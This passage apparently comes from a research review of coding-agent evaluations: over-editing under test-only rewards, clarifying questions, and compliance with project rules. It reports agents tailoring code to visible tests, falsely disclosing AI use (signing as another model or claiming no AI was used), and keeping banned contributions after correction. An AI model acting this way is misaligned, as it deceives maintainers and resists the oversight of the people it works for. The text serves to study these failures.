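Zhan and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that test-only rewards are the root cause of excessive editing. The models already edited far too much before the added training. On the test tasks, test-only training slightly reduced the number of edited lines in the two smaller models and slightly increased it in the largest. At every size, precision fell and the models became less likely to leave correct code alone. The experiment also can't show where the habit first came from, because it started with finished releases whose developers may already have used test rewards.

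The best evidence of a drift toward larger edits is that the 4B model's average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines during its training run. The cause is unclear. Smaller edits by the original 4B and 9B models were slightly more likely to pass, so the reward didn't obviously favour larger ones.

The evidence for the fix is stronger. It cut the average edit to about three lines at a similar pass rate, and the models left correct programs unchanged more often, even though the training included no correct programs. Simpler rewards that only penalised large edits also shortened them, but they lowered the pass rate in the 4B and 9B models. The 9B model's reasoning may help explain why it left correct programs alone. On those programs, the PreciseCoder version proposed more than twice as many possible bugs per thousand words as the test-only version, and it tended to leave the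 code unchanged after considering and rejecting many of them.

The improvement carried over to real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, but the results were more mixed. The 9B model resolved 32.7% of the issues after PreciseCoder training and 28.1% after test-only training. Its patches for resolved issues were 29% longer than the reference patches after PreciseCoder training and 58% longer after test-only training. At 27B, however, test-only training also reduced the excess length, from 62% to 47%, and PreciseCoder training reduced it to 42%. When the repository already contained the fix, the 27B test-only model broke it 13.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 8.9% for the PreciseCoder model.

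Needlessly rewritten lines may work just as well as the originals, but someone who asks for a bug fix usually wants the rest of the code left alone, and a reviewer has to read every changed line. The measure works best for bugs that researchers have planted, because the smallest repair is known, whereas in a real project a longer fix is sometimes better.

### Tests in the prompt

As Zhan and colleagues note, program-repair research had found by 2015 that patches could overfit, meaning that they passed the available tests but behaved wrongly on other inputs. SPR, the hand-written repair program described earlier, had no language model, so selecting patches by their test results is enough to produce overfitting. Training a model on test results could also teach it a habit that it brings to new tasks.

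Putting the tests in the prompt can show how models use them, but not which training taught them to do so. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 hard Python tasks. Four of the models were open, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Depending on the prompt, the models saw none of the tests, about half of them or all of them. Some prompts also told the models not to use the tests to write the code.

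The models solved 16% to 24% of the tasks on the first attempt without tests, and 37% to 55% when they could see all the tests. Forbidding them to use the tests made almost no difference to these scores: Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 55% without the prohibition and 57% with it. But the prohibition did change the code. Three of the open models wrote programs much closer to their original ones under it, so they seem to have reacted to the instruction while still benefiting from the tests they had read.

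Not all of this is cheating. With half the tests visible, the models solved 27% to 43% of the tasks, and a solution had to pass the hidden half as well, so the models must have learned something general about the task from the visible tests. The benchmark's tests are often more exact than its descriptions, and a programmer would also read them to find out what the client wanted. It is also odd to instruct a model to ignore tests it has just been shown.

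Some of the changes clearly made the code worse. One task was to read data from "a given URL or local file". Without tests, the models wrote code that accepted ordinary file paths. After seeing tests that used `file://` addresses, they wrote code that accepted local files only in that form, so it passed the tests but didn't handle ordinary paths. In another task, Phi-4 split its program into four smaller functions when it saw no tests, but used at most one helper function when it saw them. The program passed either way. OpenCoder once copied an empty dictionary from a test into its solution, which stopped the program from raising a required error and made it fail.

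Ben Sghaier and colleagues picked such cases by hand from tasks where the code had changed a lot, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. They attribute the behaviour to pretraining, which rewards a model for using any helpful clue. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the training, and later instruction tuning or reinforcement learning could have contributed.

### Probes of code correctness

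A model might produce faulty code even when its internal computations contain some information that the code is wrong. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* with a probe, a simple calculation that estimates a property from the numbers a model computes internally. They took pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same task and gave them to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other, then found the main direction in which the differences varied. The probe scores new code higher the further its internal numbers extend toward the "correct" end of that direction.

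On 367 tasks from BigCodeBench, the probe picked the one correct solution out of four 50% to 56% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Selecting by the models' stated confidence was right at best 25% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Selecting the solution the model gave the highest probability was right about 5% of the time.

That last figure suggests a problem with the test. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models had written the wrong ones. A model may well assign a higher probability to another model's code whether or not that code works, and the probe could partly have learned to recognise who wrote the code. When one model had written both the correct and incorrect examples used to build the probe, accuracy on BigCodeBench fell to between 12% and 33%. However, this version used only about five programming tasks,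 and it worked well for some models on an easier benchmark.

In a fairer test, each model wrote ten solutions and the probe ranked them, and the gains were much smaller. On HumanEval, the easier benchmark, the best probe picked a correct OpenCoder solution 80% of the time, compared with 77% for a random choice. Few of the differences between the probe and other ranking methods were statistically significant. The models probably do represent something related to correctness, but the evidence doesn't show that they represent their own code as wrong and still write it. Ribeiro and colleagues also define correct code as code that passes the tests, so their probe doesn't measure whether a model represents the user's intention or a project's rules.

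### Results on larger and newer models

Most of these numbers come from models that were small or old by late 2026. The models in the changed-interface study had no training data from after 2023, so its failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. An agent that runs its own code would also catch many of those errors, because calling a removed function causes a crash. It would get no error in the NumPy example, where the old function still works.

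In that study, larger models usually adopted more of the changes, but their code didn't always run more often. With documentation for altered functions, 60% of the CodeLlama 7B programs that adopted the change ran, compared with only 14% for CodeLlama 13B. Examples seem to help more consistently. All six models that Liu, Peng and colleagues tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters, scored 18 to 25 points higher with examples than with a list of names and arguments.

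The most recent evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who ran their repair tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026. It passed 86% of them, but edited 4.1 lines on average to repair a single faulty line, and only 62% of its edited lines were needed. When asked to fix programs that were already correct, it left 48% unchanged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 82% of the repair tasks, 54% of its edited lines were needed, and it left 31% of the correct programs unchanged. These much more capable models edit less than the small ones did before PreciseCoder training, but they still make unnecessary edits. Nobody outside OpenAI and DeepSeek has retrained them with a different reward, so the cause could differ from the one in the small models.

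GPT-5.6 Sol can be more careful than it is by default. When researchers added reasoning from the 9B PreciseCoder model to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, its precision rose from 62% to 66% and its pass rate rose by about a point. Qwen3.8-Max, which is also much stronger than the 9B model, gained 12 points of precision, while its pass rate fell by less than one point. Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain these gains, because a 27B model given the untrained 9B model's reasoning gained less than 3 points of precision and its pass rate fell by 7 points.

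## Experiments with vague requests and clarifying questions

In the experiments on learned habits, the prompt usually contained the information the model needed. A vague request leaves some of it out, so the model has to guess, look for evidence in the project or ask the user.

Researchers usually study vague requests by taking a complete task, removing part of the description and keeping the original tests. They compare a model's results with the full description, with the shortened one, and with the shortened one when the model can ask questions. A second model normally plays the user and answers from the full description. Because the task and tests stay the same, the differences in results show how much the missing information mattered and how much of it the model recovered.

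### A bug report without its details

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, applied this design to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise each issue so that the general problem remained clear but a coding agent could not solve it from the summary alone. One issue concerns a method that should accept byte strings, Python's format for raw data:

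| Stage | What the agent knows |
|---|---|
| Original issue | `Header.fromstring` fails when given a header as a byte string |
| Shortened issue | Some method fails on byte strings, although a similar one accepts both text and bytes |
| After one question | The failing method is `Header.fromstring` |

Claude Sonnet 4 asked which class or method failed, and GPT-4o, acting as the simulated user, named it. The simulated user had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and a list of the files to change. If these didn't contain an answer, it was supposed to say it didn't have the information.

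To test whether models notice missing details, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a random mix of original and shortened issues and told them they could ask questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the shortened issues and 8% of the originals. With a prompt stressing that success depended on having all the details, it did so on 82% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder, which performs about as well on SWE-bench, never asked a question under any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, under the strongest prompt, asked questions on more than 90% of both kinds of issue. The shortened issues were far vaguer than the originals, so a single missing detail would presumably be harder to notice.

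The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to explore the code first and ask roughly four questions, mostly about things it could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for implementation details that a person reporting a bug wouldn't know. Qwen 3 Coder needed a stricter prompt before it would ask anything. It then asked six questions on average, and sometimes searched again for the file to edit after learning which one it was.

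To test the last step, using the answers, the prompt told the models that details were missing and required them to ask questions. All six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues this way, but none did as well as with the original issues. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, solving 89% as many as it did with the originals, while Llama solved 54% as many.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report a gain of "up to 74%" from asking questions, compared with the same shortened issues when no questions were allowed. This is a relative gain, so a model that went from solving 23% of issues to 40% would have improved by 74%. The prompt forced the models to ask, so the figure measures how much answers help an agent that asks, and most of these models seldom asked unprompted. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

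### Goals, premises and vague words

Requests can be vague in different ways. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made three vague versions of each of 750 short programming problems. Here is what they would look like for a made-up request to return the three highest prices in a list, from highest to lowest:

| Kind of gap | The request becomes |
|---|---|
| Missing goal | Here is a list of prices. |
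| Missing premise | Return the three highest prices. |
| Ambiguous term | Return the three best prices, from highest to lowest. |

A script simulated the user. For example, if the original problem required descending order, the script revealed this only when the agent asked about order. Of the eleven agents, GPT5-Coder recovered the largest share of missing premises over a conversation (95%) and CodeLlama-70B the smallest (39%). GPT5-Coder also combined its questions, so it needed an average of 1.5 turns to clear up a premise, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which tended to work out its next question only after receiving the previous answer.

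In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 89% of the clarified problems and 9% of the vague ones. The gap reflects how the problems were built more than how the model handles everyday requests, since reviewers had checked that nobody could solve the vague versions without making assumptions. GPT-4o scored lowest on problems with ambiguous terms, at 7%, compared with about 10% for the other two kinds. A plausible reason for this small difference is that a missing goal is easier to notice than the ambiguity in a word like "best".

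In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between the effects of unclear goals and unclear constraints. They wrote one complete and six vague versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and ran five recent models in four harnesses. Unclear goals reduced the share of runs that finished the intended task by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced that share by only 2 points, but they reduced the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73 points.

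Some of that 73-point drop was unavoidable, because half of these versions left the restriction out of the request and the evaluators still checked whether the agent followed it. Even so, misaligned code arises in this way, because the agent can finish the job without knowing the missing rule.

The agents in this experiment could ask questions, but nobody answered them. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing the result of every run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete task:

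```
estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F
```

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is its actual result, and F is its average result with complete information. By this estimate, answers would allow the agent to complete much of its unfinished work but would leave most of the constraint violations. The formula generously assumes that every question would recover all the missing information, but answers can't help in runs where the agent never asks.

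### The newest models on freelance projects

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates more recent models on 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software, questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers questions about what the client wants. For a task about refunds, a question might ask which cancellations qualify, while the software tests check how the program treats approved and unapproved cancellations.

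GPT-6 Astra built software that passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. They scored higher on the questions about requirements, between 84% and 88%. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the question score gives partial credit, while a single failed test means the whole task counts as failed. Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better also tended to build more working software (a correlation of 0.89), but a more capable model would probably do better at both anyway.

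The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so these scores don't show how often the newest models would ask on their own. The benchmark also covers only new software, so it doesn't test whether agents follow the conventions of an existing codebase.

### Training a model to ask better questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions for a separate coding agent. They wanted it to ask for information that affects the result and that a user could provide. To find out what affects the result, they removed different kinds of information from SWE-bench issues and estimated how much each contributed to success. Error information, such as a crash message, seemed to matter most, although the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

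They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that averages four scores:

1. Non-redundancy: the issue doesn't already contain the answer.
2. Diversity: the question is specific to this issue and isn't a template that would suit any bug report.
3. Answerability: the full version of the issue contains the answer.
4. Relevance: the question concerns information that the earlier analysis found useful.

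A set of questions that fails one stage gets no credit for later stages. Otherwise, the model could score well on answerability by asking for information it had already been given.

The results on 250 shortened issues were as follows, with the same coding agent each time:

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
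| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model beat GPT-5 by only three issues, so the more important result is that it did about as well while asking 40% fewer questions. For a bug that put unexpected spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked the user to work out whether the spaces came from explicit characters or from the typesetting program's internal spacing.

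When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the agent solved only 24.4% of the issues, barely more than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the prompt. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as rarely (about 34% of the time) and still helped the agent solve 29.6%. Even after the full training, only 37% of the questions were answerable.

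### Users who don't know what they need

All these experiments assume that somebody knows the complete requirements. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) drops this assumption. In its main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge many customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking them wouldn't help, but the agent could find out by reading the logs.

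The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and the agent can discover the rest from the project's code, its records or experiments. If the submitted work breaks a requirement, the simulated user sees a consequence, such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction. The agent gets up to four submissions. This table gives the share of tasks in which the work met all five requirements:

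| Model | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, within four submissions | Complete instruction, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 30% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 59% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 28% | 63% | 81% |

The eight strongest models scored 53 to 67 points lower on their first submission with the partial instruction than with the complete one. The loss looks especially large because a submission had to meet all five requirements to count. GPT-5.6 Sol still met 49% of the individual requirements with the partial instruction, compared with 89% with the complete one.

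Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as the full specification, raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 points. None of the three models asked to write a plan first completed more tasks as a result, and two met fewer requirements, often because they stopped exploring too early and then followed an incomplete plan.

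Feedback helped mostly with the problem the user had just reported. By the next submission, these models had fixed 37% to 59% of the reported violations but at most 18% of the others. They often fixed the case the user described without satisfying the underlying rule. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, and in 21 it never fixed a violation that a check it ran had displayed.

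In these cases the agent had the evidence and didn't use it, so better questions would not have been enough. But the researchers had made sure that every requirement was discoverable, which isn't guaranteed in a real project. In SWE-Clar's source conversations, clients left some requirements out of their first request and stated about 69% of those within the first quarter of the conversation. They stated the rest later, perhaps because nobody had asked or because they hadn't thought of them yet.

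### Restating the request before or after coding

Some methods try to catch a misreading without consulting a user at all. Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, present Specine, which has a model describe what its own code does and compare that with the request:

1. The model writes a program. Separately, without seeing the program, it writes test cases from the request.
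2. Specine runs these tests and any examples supplied with the problem. If the program passes everything, the process ends.
3. Otherwise the model looks only at the code and describes the task that the code seems to solve, including its purpose, inputs and outputs.
4. The model compares this description with the original request. Using ten rules, it adds clarifications to the request, such as an explanation of a key term, a worked example or an unusual case.
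5. It writes a new program from the expanded request. Specine keeps the additions if the new program passes more tests, and repeats the process up to ten times.

REA-Coder, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM*, also checks the model's understanding before it writes any code:

1. The model writes up to 20 questions about the request, together with reference answers.
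2. It answers the questions again from the request and compares the two sets of answers. Where they disagree, it adds an explanation to the request.
3. It writes a program from the expanded request and runs the public tests.
4. If the program fails, REA-Coder hides key phrases in the request and has the model fill them in by reading the code. A wrong phrase suggests that the code and the request disagree, so it becomes a new question for the next round.

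In one problem, a program had to print the number of chemical bonds between atoms 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 1. The model's program swapped the last two numbers. When the model tried to reconstruct the hidden output instructions from this program, it got the order wrong, which exposed the mistake.

REA-Coder's largest reported gains come from weaker models with low starting scores. The largest is 345%, for the first program written, before any repairs. Qwen3-Coder originally solved 9.7% of the problems on that benchmark, and 43% with the expanded requests. On the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash went from 70% to 81%, a relative gain of 16%. The full method beat the best competing method by an average of 38% for Qwen3-Coder, but only by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

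Specine's results come from older models. On one benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 34% of problems by itself, 49% with the best competing method and 56% with Specine. Only 60% to 73% of the model's own tests were correct, and poor tests accounted for 23 of the 60 failures that Tian and Chen examined.

Not all of these gains come from understanding the request better. Both methods can add advice on how to solve the problem, such as which algorithm to use, and both give the model several attempts. They were also tested on self-contained programming problems, mostly from competitions, where the description is supposed to be complete. They can help when the model misreads a stated requirement, but comparing the code with the request won't reveal something the user never mentioned, such as whether to include cancelled orders.

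### When a question is worth asking

A question takes the user's time and may hold up the work. As a rough guide, an agent should ask when

```
(1 − p) × R > Q
```

where p is the probability that its best guess is right, R is the cost of correcting a wrong guess, and Q is the cost of the question. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user wants cancelled orders left out. If a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to put right, guessing costs 6 minutes on average, so a two-minute question is worthwhile. If the correction would take only 5 minutes, guessing costs 1 minute on average, and the agent should go ahead and mention its assumption.

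The experiments probably underestimate Q. Simulated users answer every question immediately and don't get annoyed, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users in Ambig-SWE may be more cooperative than real people. In SWE-Clar, a supervising model checks the client's replies for accuracy before the agent sees them. A real user may ignore the third question, or give a confident answer and change it after seeing the result. When a choice is easier to judge by sight, such as pages versus infinite scroll, a quick draft may be more useful than a question.

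Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on this trade-off. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long autonomous tasks, it should look for ways to avoid losing time while it waits, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. They should usually attempt the task and make their assumptions easy to see, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

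Both policies depend on the agent recognising that it has a choice to make. A request to retry failed payments seems clear until the agent reads the logs, so an agent that hasn't read them has no reason to ask a question or state an assumption.

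## Test-passing patches judged again by project rules and by maintainers

Agents can miss a project's rules just as easily. Researchers measure how often agents break these rules by regrading patches that the agents wrote for a benchmark. Some write automatic checks for a project's documented rules. Others have language models compare each patch with what reviewers asked for in the past. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to judge the patches.

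### Turning contributor guides into automatic checks

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, present SWE-CC, which covers the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. They built it in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 read each project's developer pages, pull-request templates and instruction files, and listed every obligation as a separate rule. It found 1,759.
2. It set aside rules that leave no evidence in a contributor's work and rules that depend on a reviewer's taste, which left 989. Dropping mere recommendations left 823.
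3. For each remaining rule it wrote a short program. One part finds what the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made. The other part decides whether each of these satisfies the rule, violates it or can't be settled from the evidence.
4. The researchers ran each program on made-up cases, usually one that follows the rule, one that breaks it and one where it doesn't apply.

Django's maintainers want the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a full stop, while most projects want an imperative without one. The check for this rule tests whether the line ends with a full stop, then whether its leading verb ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made". When the researchers read 3,661 commit messages, their judgment of the tense differed from the check's result for only 14.

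Knowing one project's rules helps little with another's. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resemble a rule in another project, and some rules conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids it.

Of the checks, 294 determine exactly whether a rule was followed. The other 529 look for a visible sign of compliance, such as the verb ending. Two software engineers audited 150 checks, and Dang and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 87% of all the checks are sound. Most of the faulty ones apply a rule too widely. Using only the exact checks changed the compliance rates by at most 4.7 percentage points, so the approximations don't explain the low scores.

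### Pass rates beside compliance rates

The agents worked on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, but they had to deliver commits and a pull-request description as well as the fix. In one setting, the prompt included links to the project's rules and an instruction to read them first. In the other, a file in the working directory listed every rule. The table shows four models in two open-source harnesses. Its pass rates are from the first setting, and those in the second differed by no more than two points.

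| Model and harness | Pass rate | Compliance rate, addresses given | Compliance rate, rules in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, mini-SWE-agent | 79% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 80% | 54% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 93% | 61% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 75% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 87% | 55% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenHands | 78% | 56% | 67% |
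| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenHands | 94% | 64% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenHands | 76% | 57% | 62% |

Dang and colleagues report two different shares of rules violated, 43.1% and 34.1%. The calculations behind them, with a third added for comparison, are:

```
100% − 56.9%  = 43.1%   all runs, only rules with a verdict
7.7 / 22.6    = 34.1%   test-passing runs, all rules that applied
7.7 / 18.8    ≈ 41%     test-passing runs, only rules with a verdict
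```

The 43.1% is 100% minus the average compliance rate in the first setting. It includes runs that failed the tests, although the paper's summary presents it as a figure for functionally correct patches. The 34.1% covers only test-passing runs, in which an average of 22.6 rules applied and the agent violated 7.7. But the checks were inconclusive for roughly one applicable rule in six, often because deciding would have required running tests in the full project environment. Keeping those rules in the denominator counts them as obeyed. Excluding them brings the second figure close to 43.1%, so 43.1% is the better guide to how often agents break rules that can be checked.

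The compliance rate is a poorer guide to the quality of the code. About half of the violations in test-passing runs concern the agent's process, such as committing without first running the test suite. Many of the rules cover commit messages and pull-request text. Rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as Django's requirement to disclose the tools used, had the lowest compliance, between 15% and 21% in the first setting. The paper's counts imply that these rules produced about a fifth of the verdicts and nearly two fifths of the violations. Without them, average compliance would rise from 57% to about 67%. An agent working alone can't satisfy a few of these rules, because they require a person to certify that they have read the change.

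### Rules not found and rules not followed

Although the prompt gave the rules' location, the agents tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent mishandled the page's character encoding. Attempt rates varied widely. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 76% of its OpenHands runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 3%.

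Models that read less didn't always comply less. In OpenHands, Luna obtained some of the text in 43% of runs and Gemini in 1%, yet Gemini's compliance rate was one percentage point higher. Much of the compliance probably comes from agents' default habits matching the project's rules. Agents followed 84% of the rules on Python and framework style when they had to look them up, and only one or two percentage points more when the file listed them. Commit conventions vary more between projects, and listing them in the file raised compliance from about 62% to 89%.

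Overall, the file raised compliance by about 9 points, to roughly 66%. Agents opened it in 92% of runs, so agents missing the file can't explain most of the remaining violations. Luna opened it every time and still broke about a third of the rules that applied. The exception was Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent, which opened the file in only 43% of runs and improved by one point.

An agent that has read the file must still work out which rules apply. A project has up to 167 rules, and only about a quarter apply in a typical run. Some recorded violations will also be errors in the checks. Even so, the experiment separates two of the points where a requirement can be lost. In most runs, the written rules never reached the prompt, and adding them fixed only about a fifth of the violations.

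### Rules about AI contributions

Agents rarely look for a project's rules when nobody points to them. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 issues from 49 projects with written rules on AI-assisted work. When the relevant rule wasn't in a file that the harness loads automatically, the agents opened the file containing it in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%).

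The researchers then tried quoting the rule in the instruction file. In a separate test, they let an agent finish, told it which rule it had broken and asked it to fix the violation. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring agent to the highest.

| What the rule requires | No help | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run certain checks before submitting | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
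| Don't contribute AI-written work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a particular step to a human | 0% | too few cases | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule about checks made almost no difference, but pointing out the violation afterwards nearly always worked. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of its unaided runs and in all 27 runs after a correction, so it was able to run them but rarely did by default.

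Disclosure improved less for some agents because they made false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI.

The zeros for banned contributions should be interpreted cautiously, because the user had asked for the issue to be fixed and nothing left the test machine. Agents made a local commit and wrote a pull-request description in place of a real submission. To comply, an agent had to decline and give the ban as its reason. An agent that wrote the fix and warned the user not to submit it would presumably have failed, though many users might prefer that. Failing to withdraw after the correction is harder to excuse, since the correction named the ban and asked for withdrawal. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23 of 30. Yang and colleagues suggest that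 stronger models resist correction more, but their closest comparison is 0 withdrawals out of 30 for GPT-5.5 against 2 out of 30 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Constraints from old code reviews

Documented rules tend to cover form, whereas reviewers often object to a patch's design, as in the `distinct()` case. To collect design constraints for SWE-SHIELD, Yu and colleagues had a language model work through old review discussions:

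1. The model reads a discussion six comments at a time and extracts each design suggestion with the reason for it.
2. It compares the code before and after the review to see whether the contributor adopted the suggestion.
3. It merges suggestions about the same problem into one constraint, which describes the problem, the possible solutions and the conditions under which each is suitable.
4. It matches constraints to benchmark issues. Some come from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, and others from similar discussions elsewhere in the project.

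This produced 2,458 matches. Two annotators reviewed them all, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 1,787 constraints for 495 issues in six projects.

In one Django issue, a function tries to lock a file and should return `False` if another process already holds the lock. The constraint concerns which error the function may catch:

```python
except BlockingIOError:   # the constraint: only "somebody else has the lock"
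    return False

except OSError:           # the agents: any operating-system error
    return False
```

Both versions pass the tests, but with the second, a fault unrelated to another process would look like an ordinary busy file.

Programs can't easily check constraints like this one, since a patch may satisfy them in many ways. Three language models therefore read each patch and vote on whether it satisfies the constraint, violates it or falls outside its conditions. A verdict of satisfied or violated needs two votes. On a sample of 318 patches, the verdict matched human judgment 80.8% of the time, so individual verdicts are fairly often wrong.

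Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest test pass rate, at 77%. Of its patches, 43% satisfied every constraint that applied, 36% violated at least one, and the remaining 21% had no applicable constraints. Only 35% both passed the tests and satisfied their constraints.

Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it satisfied its constraints. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another harness, 53% of the patches that passed satisfied their constraints, compared with 48% of those that failed. Yu and colleagues measure the association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was at most 0.12 for all seven agents.

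The study's design partly explains this result. The researchers left out plain functional bugs when they collected constraints, so the tests and the constraints were meant to measure different things. Errors by the judges also push any measured association towards zero. The result therefore does not show that passing patches are no better than failing ones.

It may also be unfair to judge an agent by a constraint taken from the review of the fix itself. The reviewer may have stated the constraint only after seeing a human contributor's patch, in which case an agent that starts from the code as it was before the fix can't look it up.

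### Constraints with tests of their own

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids model judges by using constraints that a test can check. Each of its 303 tasks pairs a requirement from a real code review with a suitable place in another project, where a model plants a bug. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the constraint. It also has two reference patches, one that passes both sets and one that fixes the bug but breaks the constraint.

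One task is to fix a bug in exporting tables to the file format of Stata, a statistics program. The export silently accepts data types it can't handle, when it should raise an error. The task's constraint is that the error message must name the offending type. A patch that raises an error with a vague message passes the test for the bug fix but violates this constraint.

The agents attempted every task twice, once with only the bug report and once with the constraint written out as well. Each arrow shows the effect of adding it:

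| Model | Fixed the bug | Share of those fixes that met the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% → 75% | 55% → 70% | 41% → 53% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72% → 62% | 51% → 64% | 36% → 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70% → 67% | 54% → 64% | 38% → 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% → 9% | 21% → 46% | 3% → 4% |

The last column is the product of the other two, as in the earlier formula for the probability of acceptable code. Stating the constraint raised the second factor for every model but lowered the first, by 10 points for GPT-5.4 mini. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement makes the repair more complicated. They ran each model only once per task and setting, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

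Even when the prompt included the constraint, 221 of the 644 patches that fixed the bug (34%) violated it. The agent had only one short requirement to remember, rather than a file of a hundred. The three stronger models did worst when the constraint required them to cover more cases than the one in the bug report, or to release files and other resources properly. They did better at preserving the order of arguments and at distinguishing a missing value from an empty one. This pattern is consistent with a tendency to fix only the reported symptom.

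He et al. kept a task only if some natural fix would violate its constraint, so the 34% doesn't estimate how often agents break constraints in ordinary work.

### Maintainers who don't know who wrote the patch

A maintainer can weigh all of this at once and decide whether the patch is good enough. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, and published their verdicts in March 2026. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. METR didn't tell them which patches were AI-written. The AI patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

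The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although each project had once merged every one of them. Standards may have changed since, and reviewers differ. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. Its published gaps imply that on average the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and had acceptable patches for about 23%:

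```
without adjustment:  57.6% − 22.7%         = 34.9 points
with adjustment:     57.6% − 22.7% / 0.68  = 24.2 points
```

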